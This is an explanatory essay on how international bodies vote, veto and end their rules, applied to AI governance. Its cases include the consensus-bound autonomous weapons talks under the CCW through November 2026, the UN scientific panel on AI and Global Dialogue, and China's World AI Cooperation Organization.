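# Votes, vetoes and end dates in international AI governance

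## How international bodies decide, and how their rules end

International AI governance is the effort by states to agree on common rules for building and using AI systems, and to set up bodies to administer them. Such a body can be a standing organization with its own staff, like the agencies of the United Nations, or just a regular meeting of the states that joined a treaty. Its founders have to decide how many members must agree before it can act, and how long its rules last.

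These choices affect how fast a body can respond to events and its legitimacy, meaning whether those affected believe it has the right to decide, either because of how it decides or what it achieves. States have little experience with either choice in AI, but a great deal in trade, health, lending and defence, where they have founded hundreds of organizations since 1944 with rules that vary widely.

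### From a simple majority to a veto for everyone

The UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, settles ordinary questions by simple majority, which means more than half of the votes cast. A supermajority rule requires a larger share, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member governments vote on EU laws, normally needs the support of at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, passed the Council under this rule in 2024. Since 55% of 27 rounds up to 15 states, any 13 can block a law. A smaller group can also block one if it includes at least four states with more than 35% of the population.

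The EU Council's rule is also a double majority, because a proposal has to pass two counts, one by state and one by population. Other bodies combine a count of states with one weighted by money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review by a research group, gives the example of the International Development Association, the arm of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. Amending its charter takes three-fifths of the members and four-fifths of the voting power.

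The World Bank uses weighted voting, under which members hold different numbers of votes, set by money, usage, population or negotiation, so "voting power" there differs from the number of members. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic distress, also weights votes, largely by the size of each member's economy. Changing the IMF's weights takes 85% of the votes. The United States holds more than 15%, so it is the only member that can block a change alone.

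That is a veto, the power of one member to stop a decision that the others support, though here it results from the voting arithmetic. In the UN Security Council, the veto is explicit. A substantive resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. During the Cold War, disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union often left the Council unable to act.

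Unanimity and consensus both give every member a veto. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes. For example, the parties to ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, must agree unanimously before they admit a new member. Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, and nobody has to vote for it. NATO decides by consensus. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) recounts that in March 2011 France wanted political control of the bombing campaign in Libya to stay outside the alliance, while Turkey wanted NATO to have it and blocked NATO's operational planning.

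Consensus is a much less demanding rule when members can fall back on a vote. IMF directors rarely vote, but they can all add up the voting weights, and a "consensus" there means that the supporters would win a vote. At the Inter-American Development Bank, which also decides mostly by consensus, loan proposals have been dropped from the agenda because they would have lost a formal vote. Payton, in separate work on consensus procedures, calls this bargaining in "the shadow of the vote". An outnumbered state has no such reason to give way if the treaty doesn't provide for a vote.

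Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough parties object by a deadline. The main treaties on ship safety and pollution use this procedure for technical amendments because waiting for each government to ratify them would take years. If too few parties object to block an amendment, it binds every party except those that objected.

### How a rule ends

Treaties provide for their own end, or for a second look, in a few standard ways.

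- A sunset clause ends a rule or treaty on a set date unless its members renew it. The treaty behind the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, took effect in 1952 for fifty years and lapsed in 2002.
- A renewal clause lets members prolong a rule by a fresh decision. The Security Council gives most peacekeeping missions a fixed term and votes again before it runs out, as it has done for its force in Cyprus since the 1960s.
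- A review clause requires members to re-examine a rule on a set date but leaves it in force meanwhile. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to do this, and the treaty continues even when they fail to agree on a word.
- A withdrawal clause lets one member leave while the rule goes on binding the rest. The United Kingdom used the EU's in order to leave in January 2020.

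These clauses alter the effect of the voting rule because they change the default outcome, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. A rule with no end date stays in force by default, so a single member with a veto can protect it against all the others. If the rule has an end date, that member can end it by vetoing its renewal. The Security Council's measures against North Korea contain both arrangements. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them had a term of about a year. In March 2024, thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew the panel, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April, and the sanctions stayed in force without its reports.

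A state that cannot block an organization's decisions may still want the right to leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans treat this right as a kind of insurance that persuades weak states to join bodies that stronger ones are likely to dominate. In their regression, which covers organizations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously, as the insurance idea predicts.

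### The price of agreement and the price of losing

The standard explanation for why people accept a voting rule under which they can lose comes from *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They imagined a person who has to choose a voting rule for a group before knowing what the group will vote on. If the group has N members and k of them must agree before it can act, the person expects two kinds of cost, both of which depend on k.

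External costs, E(k), are the losses she expects from decisions that others take against her interests. They are highest when k is 1. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order repairs to his own street at the taxpayers' expense, so residents order too many repairs and all share the bill. E(k) falls as k rises and reaches zero at k = N, because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her.

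Decision costs, D(k), are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with k, and steeply as k nears unanimity. If only 60 of 100 people must agree, someone else can take the place of a person who refuses, but if all 100 must agree, each knows that the deal cannot go ahead without him, and at least some will hold out for better terms.

The best rule is the k that minimizes E(k) + D(k). If bargaining took no time or effort, that would be unanimity. Because it does, lowering the threshold from unanimity to, say, 90% may reduce the burden of bargaining by more than it increases the risk. The best k also depends on the subject, since some decisions would hurt the losers much more than others. International practice fits this reasonably well. Forethought finds the strictest thresholds mostly around money, security and changes to a founding treaty, and the EU Council, which decides many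 matters by majority, requires unanimity for tax and security.

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply the same reasoning to states, with "exploitation costs" in place of external costs. A stricter rule makes decisions harder to reach but protects members from being outvoted. They expect states with similar interests to accept lower thresholds, because none has much to fear from the others. They consider all the existing systems unsatisfactory and mainly blame the difficulty of the design problem rather than the great powers. They propose quadratic voting, under which a member can buy extra votes at a price that rises with the square of the number, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100. A state with a great deal at stake could then outweigh several mildly opposed states without holding a veto. They concede that governments are unlikely to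 adopt it soon.

The model leaves out enforcement, which matters a lot between states. Usually no court or police force can make a sovereign state carry out a decision it voted against. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* accounts for this. In their model, an outvoted country complies only if it expects to gain more from future cooperation than it loses by complying today. Unanimity is then the best system under a wide range of conditions, because no country has agreed to anything it would rather ignore. Majority voting works when members value the future enough, which is more likely if governments are stable, if the organization makes many decisions, or if members mostly want the same things.

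Blake and Payton argue that voting rules also affect which states join. A state that expects to lose most votes may stay out. When bauxite producers founded an association in the 1970s, Australia, the only developed country among them, insisted on unanimity, and the others accepted this to keep Australia in. No voting rule that Blake and Payton consider gives states everything they want at once: control over outcomes, the right members, compliance and a quick response to changing needs.

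### A one percent chance of objection

A little arithmetic shows how quickly decision costs can grow with numbers. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years, has 128 parties and works by consensus. Suppose that each of 128 states blocks a given proposal with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. Consensus requires that none of them does:

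0.99^128 ≈ 0.28

If any one of 128 states can block a proposal, and each independently has a 1% chance of objecting, the proposal fails nearly three times out of four. Under a two-thirds rule, the same proposal needs 86 votes in favour, so 43 states would have to object to defeat it. The expected number of objections is 1.28, and the chance of reaching 43 is less than one in 10^50.

The result depends heavily on the size of the body, and on the 1%:

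| Members | Consensus succeeds if each blocks 1% of the time | Consensus succeeds if each blocks 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 27 | 76% | 25% |
| 128 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 193 | 14% | under 0.01% |

For 128 states to reach consensus nine times in ten, each would have to block fewer than one proposal in 1,200.

Real objections are not independent, though, because states act in blocs. This makes consensus easier to reach but a two-thirds majority harder. If the 128 states formed eight blocs of sixteen that always acted together, and each bloc objected 1% of the time, consensus would succeed 92% of the time, because the objections would fall on the same few proposals. Under a two-thirds rule, scattered objections almost never defeat a proposal, but 43 states with a common interest can defeat any proposal they oppose.

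Objections also persist from year to year. A government that objects to a ban because it would lose a weapon it is developing will object next year for the same reason. One such state out of 128 is enough to bring the success rate for that proposal close to zero, even if the other 127 agree. Under the independent model, by contrast, a proposal fails only by chance, and five attempts would give about an 80% chance of at least one success.

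Drafters can find out who will object to a proposal and weaken the text until nobody does, so a body that works by consensus may adopt most of the proposals put to it and still achieve little. A state that dislikes a proposal may also keep quiet and let a bolder state take the blame for blocking it. For both reasons, a count of formal objections will tend to understate how much the consensus rule limits what a body achieves.

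### Evidence from several hundred organizations

Blake and Payton looked at the rules that states choose when they found an organization. They identified 334 organizations created between 1944 and 2005 and found voting rules for 266 of them, taking in each case the rule that the highest body uses for ordinary policy. About 44% started with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 18% with weighted votes. (Consensus has no category of its own in these data.)

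The more founding members an organization has, the less likely it is to require unanimity. For an organization with no special features, the predicted chance of a unanimity rule is about 50% with five founding members and 25% with fifteen. Beyond forty, it is close to zero, and the chance of majority voting is above 90%. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, likewise connect states' willingness to give up the national veto ("pooling") to the number of members and the range of policies the organization covers.

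An organization's subject also affects its voting rule. In Blake and Payton's estimates, dealing with security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points, and being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points. Being open to all states usually goes with majority voting, while dealing with security usually goes with vetoes, so past practice doesn't clearly predict which rule a body would have if it were open to all states and dealt with the military dangers of AI. Whether the founders are democracies made no detectable difference in these data. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, do find a link between the members' type of government and an organization's design, but only in general-purpose organizations.

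Founding rules only partly explain how international bodies decide, because consensus has spread. Using data on 219 organizations, Gould (2016) finds that consensus rose abruptly, which is odd if large bodies need majority voting to function. Gould attributes the rise partly to the opacity of consensus, because democratic governments like to strike international bargains out of public view.

It is hard to tell whether a voting rule changes what an organization does, because states pick unanimity for the subjects they find most sensitive. A security body, for example, might be slow under any rule. One way to address this problem is to compare each organization with its own past. Across 30 organizations between 1980 and 2011, the main decision-making bodies became more productive in the long run as they moved toward majority voting. A move from the lower quartile (0.12) to the upper quartile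 (0.37) on a pooling scale, where 0 means that every member can block a decision, was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an index of yearly output. A score of 1 on the output index means that output matches the body's past average. After the Lisbon Treaty of 2009 extended majority voting in the EU, the EU's score on the output index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, or about 120 decisions.

That is decent evidence that majority voting speeds up decision-making, but it has weaknesses. The effect loses statistical significance under some reasonable changes to the model. In organizations that ran almost entirely on consensus, output fell at first when they introduced a little majority voting. Counting decisions also gives a landmark treaty the same weight as a routine statement.

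A survey of people who work at international organizations (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) supports the same conclusion. According to Forethought's summary, respondents saw less problem-solving where consensus rules applied, and more where the organization was regional, had an independent secretariat or had habits of real deliberation. These are perceptions, and the same difficulty with sensitive subjects applies to them. The features associated with higher perceived legitimacy in the survey were regional membership, access for groups other than states, and deliberation. Consensus was not among them, although its defenders usually claim that it provides legitimacy.

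In *Constitutions of international organisations*, Panke, Hohlstein and Polat examined the rules of more than 110 organizations and found that many allow delegates to debate but limit how long they can do so. These limits speed up decisions but risk reducing their quality and legitimacy.

The worry about weighted voting is that large economies will exploit it. *The global democratic deficit* (2026), which covers more than 60 organizations, finds that where votes depend on financial contributions, these economies can steer an organization's resources toward the partners they prefer. It finds no sign of this in more democratic institutions such as the UN.

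The public seems to care about both procedure and results. Dellmuth and Tallberg gave people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States information about seven international organizations, including the Security Council and the UN climate convention. Information about how an organization decides and information about how well it performs both changed how legitimate people thought it was. A consensus body that seldom reaches a decision therefore cannot rely on fair procedure alone to keep public support.

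## Thirteen years of consensus in the autonomous weapons talks

The longest attempt to settle an AI question by consensus is in Geneva, where states have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties disagree about whether to add a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets by themselves once activated. A drone that flies itself to an area but relies on a human operator to choose the target and give the order to fire does not count.

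The same few governments have objected for years in the CCW, where consensus among 128 parties would be hard to reach even if objections were random.

### From a first meeting to a list of elements

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, began campaigning for a ban in 2013. In November of that year the parties agreed to hold a first meeting of experts the following spring. The talks later moved to a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. The group also works by consensus and can only make recommendations. The parties make the decisions at their annual meetings and at a larger Review Conference every five years.

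Supporters of a ban hoped to start negotiating in 2019. According to the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, Russia blocked the necessary consensus, and the parties settled for more expert discussion. Their next major chance was the Review Conference of December 2021. Before it met, several delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the experts' draft report, so the group's Belgian chair could issue it only as a summary under his own responsibility. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, concluded that this left the Review Conference with little to build on. The conference ended without an agreement to negotiate. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents.

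In 2023 the parties gave the experts three years to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature. In diplomacy, an "instrument" can be any agreed text, binding or not, so states that wanted a treaty and states that didn't could both accept the wording. The Stop Killer Robots campaign argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the real purpose of such a long mandate was to keep the subject away from the UN General Assembly, where the military powers have no veto.

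The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, the last day of their last session. The report characterizes autonomous weapons and affirms that complying with international humanitarian law (the law of war) requires human judgment and control. It also contains restrictions on systems that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version has no references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable or traceable, because Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing them.

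### Objections to agendas and to single words

The CCW requires consensus on procedure as well as substance. The parties have to confirm the rules of procedure and adopt an agenda before formal debate can begin, so one delegation can hold up a meeting without saying anything about weapons.

At the annual meeting in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules only if non-governmental organizations spoke once each, informally, after the states had finished. Austria, Germany, Japan, Ukraine and the United States were among those that refused this condition. The dispute took up almost all of the first of three days, as an argument about the rules had the year before (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The parties never confirmed the rules and held the rest of the meeting informally.

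A year later, the states cut the annual meeting from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and approved the dates of the next sessions. Varella (2025) adds in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* that it seemed hard to find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 Review Conference. The Eastern European states had given up their turn to nominate a president, and a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, eventually took the job.

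Arguments over wording can be just as slow. At one session the experts debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom supported it, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred stronger wording that included "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, records the reasons. Russia considered the phrase subjective and unrelated to international law, and the United States objected that it was a new term and not an existing legal requirement. The wording matters because states that accept a phrase in a non-binding report can expect it to reappear as agreed language in a draft treaty.

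### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted a paper asking the other parties to start negotiating a binding protocol. The protocol would ban certain categories of autonomous weapon, restrict the development and use of others, and keep humans responsible for the use of force. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organizations asked for a one-year mandate.

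The delegates stalled before they reached the paper. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that Russia objected to the agenda and demanded that the EU and other observer organizations make all their statements in a single session at the end of the week. Thöni suspended the opening session soon after it began, and later objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. According to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, published the week before, Russia wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine. If so, the objection that took up so much of the conference's time had little to do with autonomous weapons. The objection also prevented the parties from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols, which is the purpose of a Review Conference.

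Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules. If nearly all of them were parties to the CCW, they had more than the 86 votes a two-thirds rule would require. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States instead proposed a five-year process to discuss non-binding guidelines.

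Thöni told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. To many diplomats, the word implies a treaty. The parties replaced it with "elaborate" (some reports have "develop"). Peru helped broker the compromise, and the negotiators announced it at 4:30 on Saturday morning, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

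The mandate gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. The Turkish broadcaster Anews reports that in 2028 they will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The 2023 mandate covered only "elements of an instrument", so drafting the instrument itself is a small advance, but its legal status is as open as it was in 2023. An objector will also have at least three more chances to veto: over the text, over the recommendation on its legal form, and over the adoption of any protocol.

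The opponents behaved differently. According to a summary by the Romanian outlet Antena 3, diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said that the American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The same summary lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had, however, endorsed a joint statement in 2025 that they were ready to negotiate an instrument. Both accounts could be true, since an instrument need not be binding. No vote was held, so there is no official count to check them against.

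Much of the bargaining took place in private, without campaigners or states that are not party to the convention. On the last day, the delegation of Egypt, one of those states, shouted at the president in protest.

### The same question in New York

On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee voted on a resolution urging negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The committee deals with disarmament, and all 193 UN members can vote in it. 163 states voted in favour, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe, a position that a French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity.

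Earlier resolutions had drawn similar support in the full Assembly, passing by 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The 2024 resolution only set up informal consultations, because the United States and a few others vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate. The 2026 text urged negotiations and still won 163 votes, so the great majority of states had not needed the weaker version to vote in favour.

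But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Four of the five states that voted no in New York are parties to the CCW, and any one of them could block the mandate in Geneva.

### Why the least willing state sets the limit

*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) uses game theory to model consensus, with each member able to support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. The model helps to explain why having many supporters made so little difference.

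The model measures each choice against standing aside. Let h be how much a member likes the proposal (a negative number if it dislikes it) and Δ the cost of taking a public position. Open support then pays h − Δ. A veto pays G − βL, where G is the immediate gain from blocking, L is the future cooperation that the member would lose by blocking, and β is the weight it gives to the future. The member's best choice is therefore:

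- support, if h > Δ;
- otherwise standing aside, if G ≤ βL;
- otherwise a veto.

A member's gain from blocking, G, is smaller than its dislike of the proposal, because a veto forces it to take a public position, may bring an extra penalty for being the one who blocked, and gives up the benefit of having any decision at all. With the paper's illustrative values, these losses total 1.25, so a member with h = −1 stands aside even though it opposes the proposal. A member with h = −1.5 gains 0.25 from blocking, and will block only if it values the future cooperation at stake at less than 0.25. A member that mildly likes the proposal may also stand aside, so a record of consensus doesn't distinguish quiet supporters from quiet opponents.

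Proposals also differ in how much they demand. Each member blocks any proposal that demands more than its limit, so the lowest limit decides what can pass, however many members would accept more. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the number of states declaring themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons rose from 42 to 76. In the model, this increase helps only if it raises the limit of the least willing state, for example by making a veto more embarrassing.

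Willingness to compromise can also lead to weaker agreements. A member may accept a demanding proposal because it fears that a veto would end serious cooperation. In a two-member example with demands on a scale from 0 to 1, this fear makes demands of up to 0.9 acceptable. But if the proposer can return with a milder text after a veto, the threat is no longer credible, because both members would rather agree on that text than go without cooperation. In the alternative equilibrium that van Elteren and Kleshnina describe, only demands of up to 0.5 pass. Something similar probably happened in Geneva, where the majority preferred a weak mandate to none and its opponents had good reason to expect this.

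The study compares the model with the records of the Antarctic Treaty, whose consultative parties have governed the continent by consensus for more than sixty years. Of 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991, the study classifies 366 as proposals either to revise an existing arrangement or to establish a new one. The parties adopted 80% of the proposed revisions at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38% of the proposals for new arrangements. The gap is 28 percentage points after adjustment for the period, the agenda route and whether a proposal concerned a particular site.

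In 2022 all but one member of the Antarctic Treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for emperor penguins. China still opposed it in 2025, but that year it co-sponsored a revised management plan for a single penguin colony, which passed. If a revision fails, the old plan can usually stay in force, whereas blocking new protection gives an objector the outcome it wants.

The gap narrows with time. In a smaller sample with longer follow-up, 97% of revisions and 83% of new proposals led to an adopted instrument within two meetings. The adjusted difference is about 10 percentage points, but it could be zero under some other ways of matching the papers. Many revisions follow from scheduled reviews, and new proposals may be more ambitious, which could explain part of the gap. The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it, because these patterns were identified after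 the records had been seen.

These figures suggest that a protocol on autonomous weapons would start slowly, because it would be a new arrangement. But most of the new Antarctic proposals in the follow-up sample passed within two meetings, so novelty is a poor explanation for thirteen years of delay. Military advantage is a better one, because it persists from one meeting to the next.

### Staying in or leaving

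The main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the states with the weapons take part in it. In 2024 the United States, China, India, Israel, France and the United Kingdom all called it the right or most appropriate forum. A ban works only if these states choose to comply, so their consent is worth waiting for, much as Maggi and Morelli's model would suggest. The CCW's best precedent is its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon that armies were developing but had hardly used. The United States, Russia and China all joined it. Switzerland made a similar case after the 2026 conference, welcoming the major powers' willingness to help draft a common text.

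Brazil had answered this argument in 2024. Varella reports that Brazil agreed that having every major player in the talks was an advantage, but denied that this was "an absolute value" that could justify indefinite delay. The CCW's parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

The treaty allows states to start negotiations over an objection. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, he convenes a conference open to all states. By September 2026, 70 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, though not necessarily by this route. However, Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the convention itself, which was adopted by consensus, so an objecting state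 could still block the final protocol.

States can instead negotiate outside the forums that work by consensus, as they have done for three major weapons bans. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to limit anti-personnel landmines, so Canada invited willing states to write a complete ban. They finished it in under a year, at a conference in Oslo whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, failed to get them and stayed out. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions, which took about fifteen months. The General Assembly decided by majority vote in December 2016 to convene a conference on nuclear weapons, which the CCW does not cover. The conference adopted a ban the following July by 122 votes to 1.

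| Ban | Adopted | Parties | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | about 160 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | over 110 | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | over 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

All three were much faster than the CCW, and members of the landmine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United Kingdom and France joined the first two treaties. But the bans have not reliably restrained the powers that stayed out. Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Their absence has also affected members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty since 2025, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

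If the military powers stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, it would have the same weakness, though it might reach more of the likely users than the nuclear ban does. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told KPBS that some of these weapons are easy to buy or even build, which means many smaller states will soon have to decide whether to acquire them.

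The possibility of negotiating elsewhere also matters inside the CCW. Observers quoted by Al Bayan want states to consider an outside process if the consensus rule keeps blocking a treaty. If the United States and Russia believed that the majority would start one in 2028, they would expect to lose influence over the text by vetoing, as the United States did in Oslo by refusing to compromise. But they have little reason to believe this, because for thirteen years the majority has accepted whatever mandate it could get.

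## The UN panel and the Shanghai organization, formed without the United States

The UN General Assembly can create bodies that no state can veto, though it cannot make a military power negotiate about its weapons. For AI, it has created a scientific panel and an annual conference. China has founded an AI organization in Shanghai that any state can apply to join. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members and has not signed the Shanghai agreement.

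### Terms that every state let through

Both UN bodies originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. In it, states promised to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which would assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would meet. They left the details to a later resolution.

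Negotiators started from a "zero draft" in March 2025. The first revision proposed an independent committee to help choose the panel's members, and a Dialogue fully open to non-state groups. The second revision gave governments more control over appointments and limited non-state groups to a single plenary segment of the Dialogue. The draft also confined both bodies to non-military AI. GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, a commentary by a digital-rights organization that took part in the consultations, objects that this could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. China and the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, refused to support the draft because they wanted governments to keep the leading role and developing countries to get more help writing their own AI policies.

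The Assembly adopted the final terms on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Any state could have asked for one, but a state that expected to lose had little to gain from it. The same is true in the other bodies that reach consensus when a vote is possible.

### The vote on the members

Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's technology office. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

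Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine objected to one member, the Russian AI regulation specialist Andrei Neznamov. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39. The Associated Press report gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention.

The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. This did not affect the result, because the Assembly counts only votes for and against. With 119 such votes, a simple majority required 60 and a two-thirds majority required 80.

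Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the selection had not been transparent.

The panel only assesses evidence and publishes the results, so the complaint about authority makes more sense as a worry about what might follow. The first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty two years later, and a government that wants no global rules on AI has some reason to oppose a panel that might lead to them. The complaint about the selection is stronger, because UN officials had narrowed thousands of candidates to 40 and the states could only accept or refuse the finished list.

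The panel includes two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer, who has retired from the University of Colorado. Members serve as individuals, so the two could join even though the United States voted against the list.

The vote appointed 40 people to the panel for three years, but it did not oblige any state to accept their findings or any company to answer their questions. Assembly resolutions can decide internal UN matters, such as appointments, but on almost everything else they are only recommendations.

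The Assembly will have to fill the seats again in early 2029. An end date like this is fairly safe when a majority can renew the appointments. Russia's veto was enough to close the panel on North Korea, but the United States would need to persuade most of the voting states to close this one.

### Who approves the findings

The panel's members write and approve their own reports. Governments discuss the results at the Dialogue but have no vote on the wording. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments go through the summary of each major report line by line and approve it by consensus. This can take many days and tends to soften the text, but governments find it hard to dismiss a summary they have approved.

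Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), writing for a group at Oxford University, proposed a compromise between these two arrangements in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while the UN talks were still at the zero draft. They wanted to combine scientific rigor with political legitimacy by dividing the work. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to governments or companies would write an annual report and agree on it by consensus. The committee would draw on four working groups, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use for development. The Assembly would elect a council of 40 states, for three-year terms, to approve the report.

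The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council, or 27 states, agreed to change it. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a footnote saying so. The council would try to approve the whole report by consensus and, failing that, would need the same two-thirds. If the United States had sat on such a council, it could have added a footnote objecting to every passage, but it could not have blocked the report alone.

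Morse and colleagues departed from the IPCC's consensus rule mainly because they wanted an AI report every year, and an IPCC assessment takes five years or more. They also expected the AI panel to cover a much wider range of issues than a traditional scientific panel, which would give governments more to disagree about.

The plan is less clear about what happens if the council refuses to approve a report. Fourteen of the 40 states could deny it the two-thirds majority it needs. If the experts' text stood anyway, the vote would have very little effect. If it did not, those fourteen states could block the report. The damage would be limited, because each working group would already have published its findings in draft.

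The proposal also depends on who sits on the council. It would reserve three or four seats for each region and fill the rest by open election, with an informal understanding that the leading AI countries would win some of them. According to the proposal, excluding those countries would significantly undermine the panel's credibility. But this understanding only helps if they want seats, and in 2026 the United States was arguing that the panel should not exist.

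Because the Assembly did not create a council of states, governments have some influence over who writes the reports but none over the text. This protects the findings from vetoes but gives governments no reason to support them.

### The first Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under its terms, the co-chairs summarize the discussion, and governments do not negotiate a joint text. Nobody can block the summary, but it isn't binding. GPD had asked for a similar arrangement in 2025, fearing that a text negotiated only by states would exclude everyone else.

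A few days before the meeting, the scientific panel warned that governments may get the evidence they need about AI too late to use it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, found that officials in Geneva had little hope of a treaty. The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, called finding agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

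The second Dialogue will take place in 2027. The Global Digital Compact is due for a high-level review during the Assembly session that opens that September, and states could use the review to reconsider both bodies.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among them. Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, had signed by early August, and in November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. India, Japan and all EU members are absent from the August list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO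 for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China.

The organization deals only with civilian AI. Its main tasks are to train people in developing countries, match states that need AI services with suppliers, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together.

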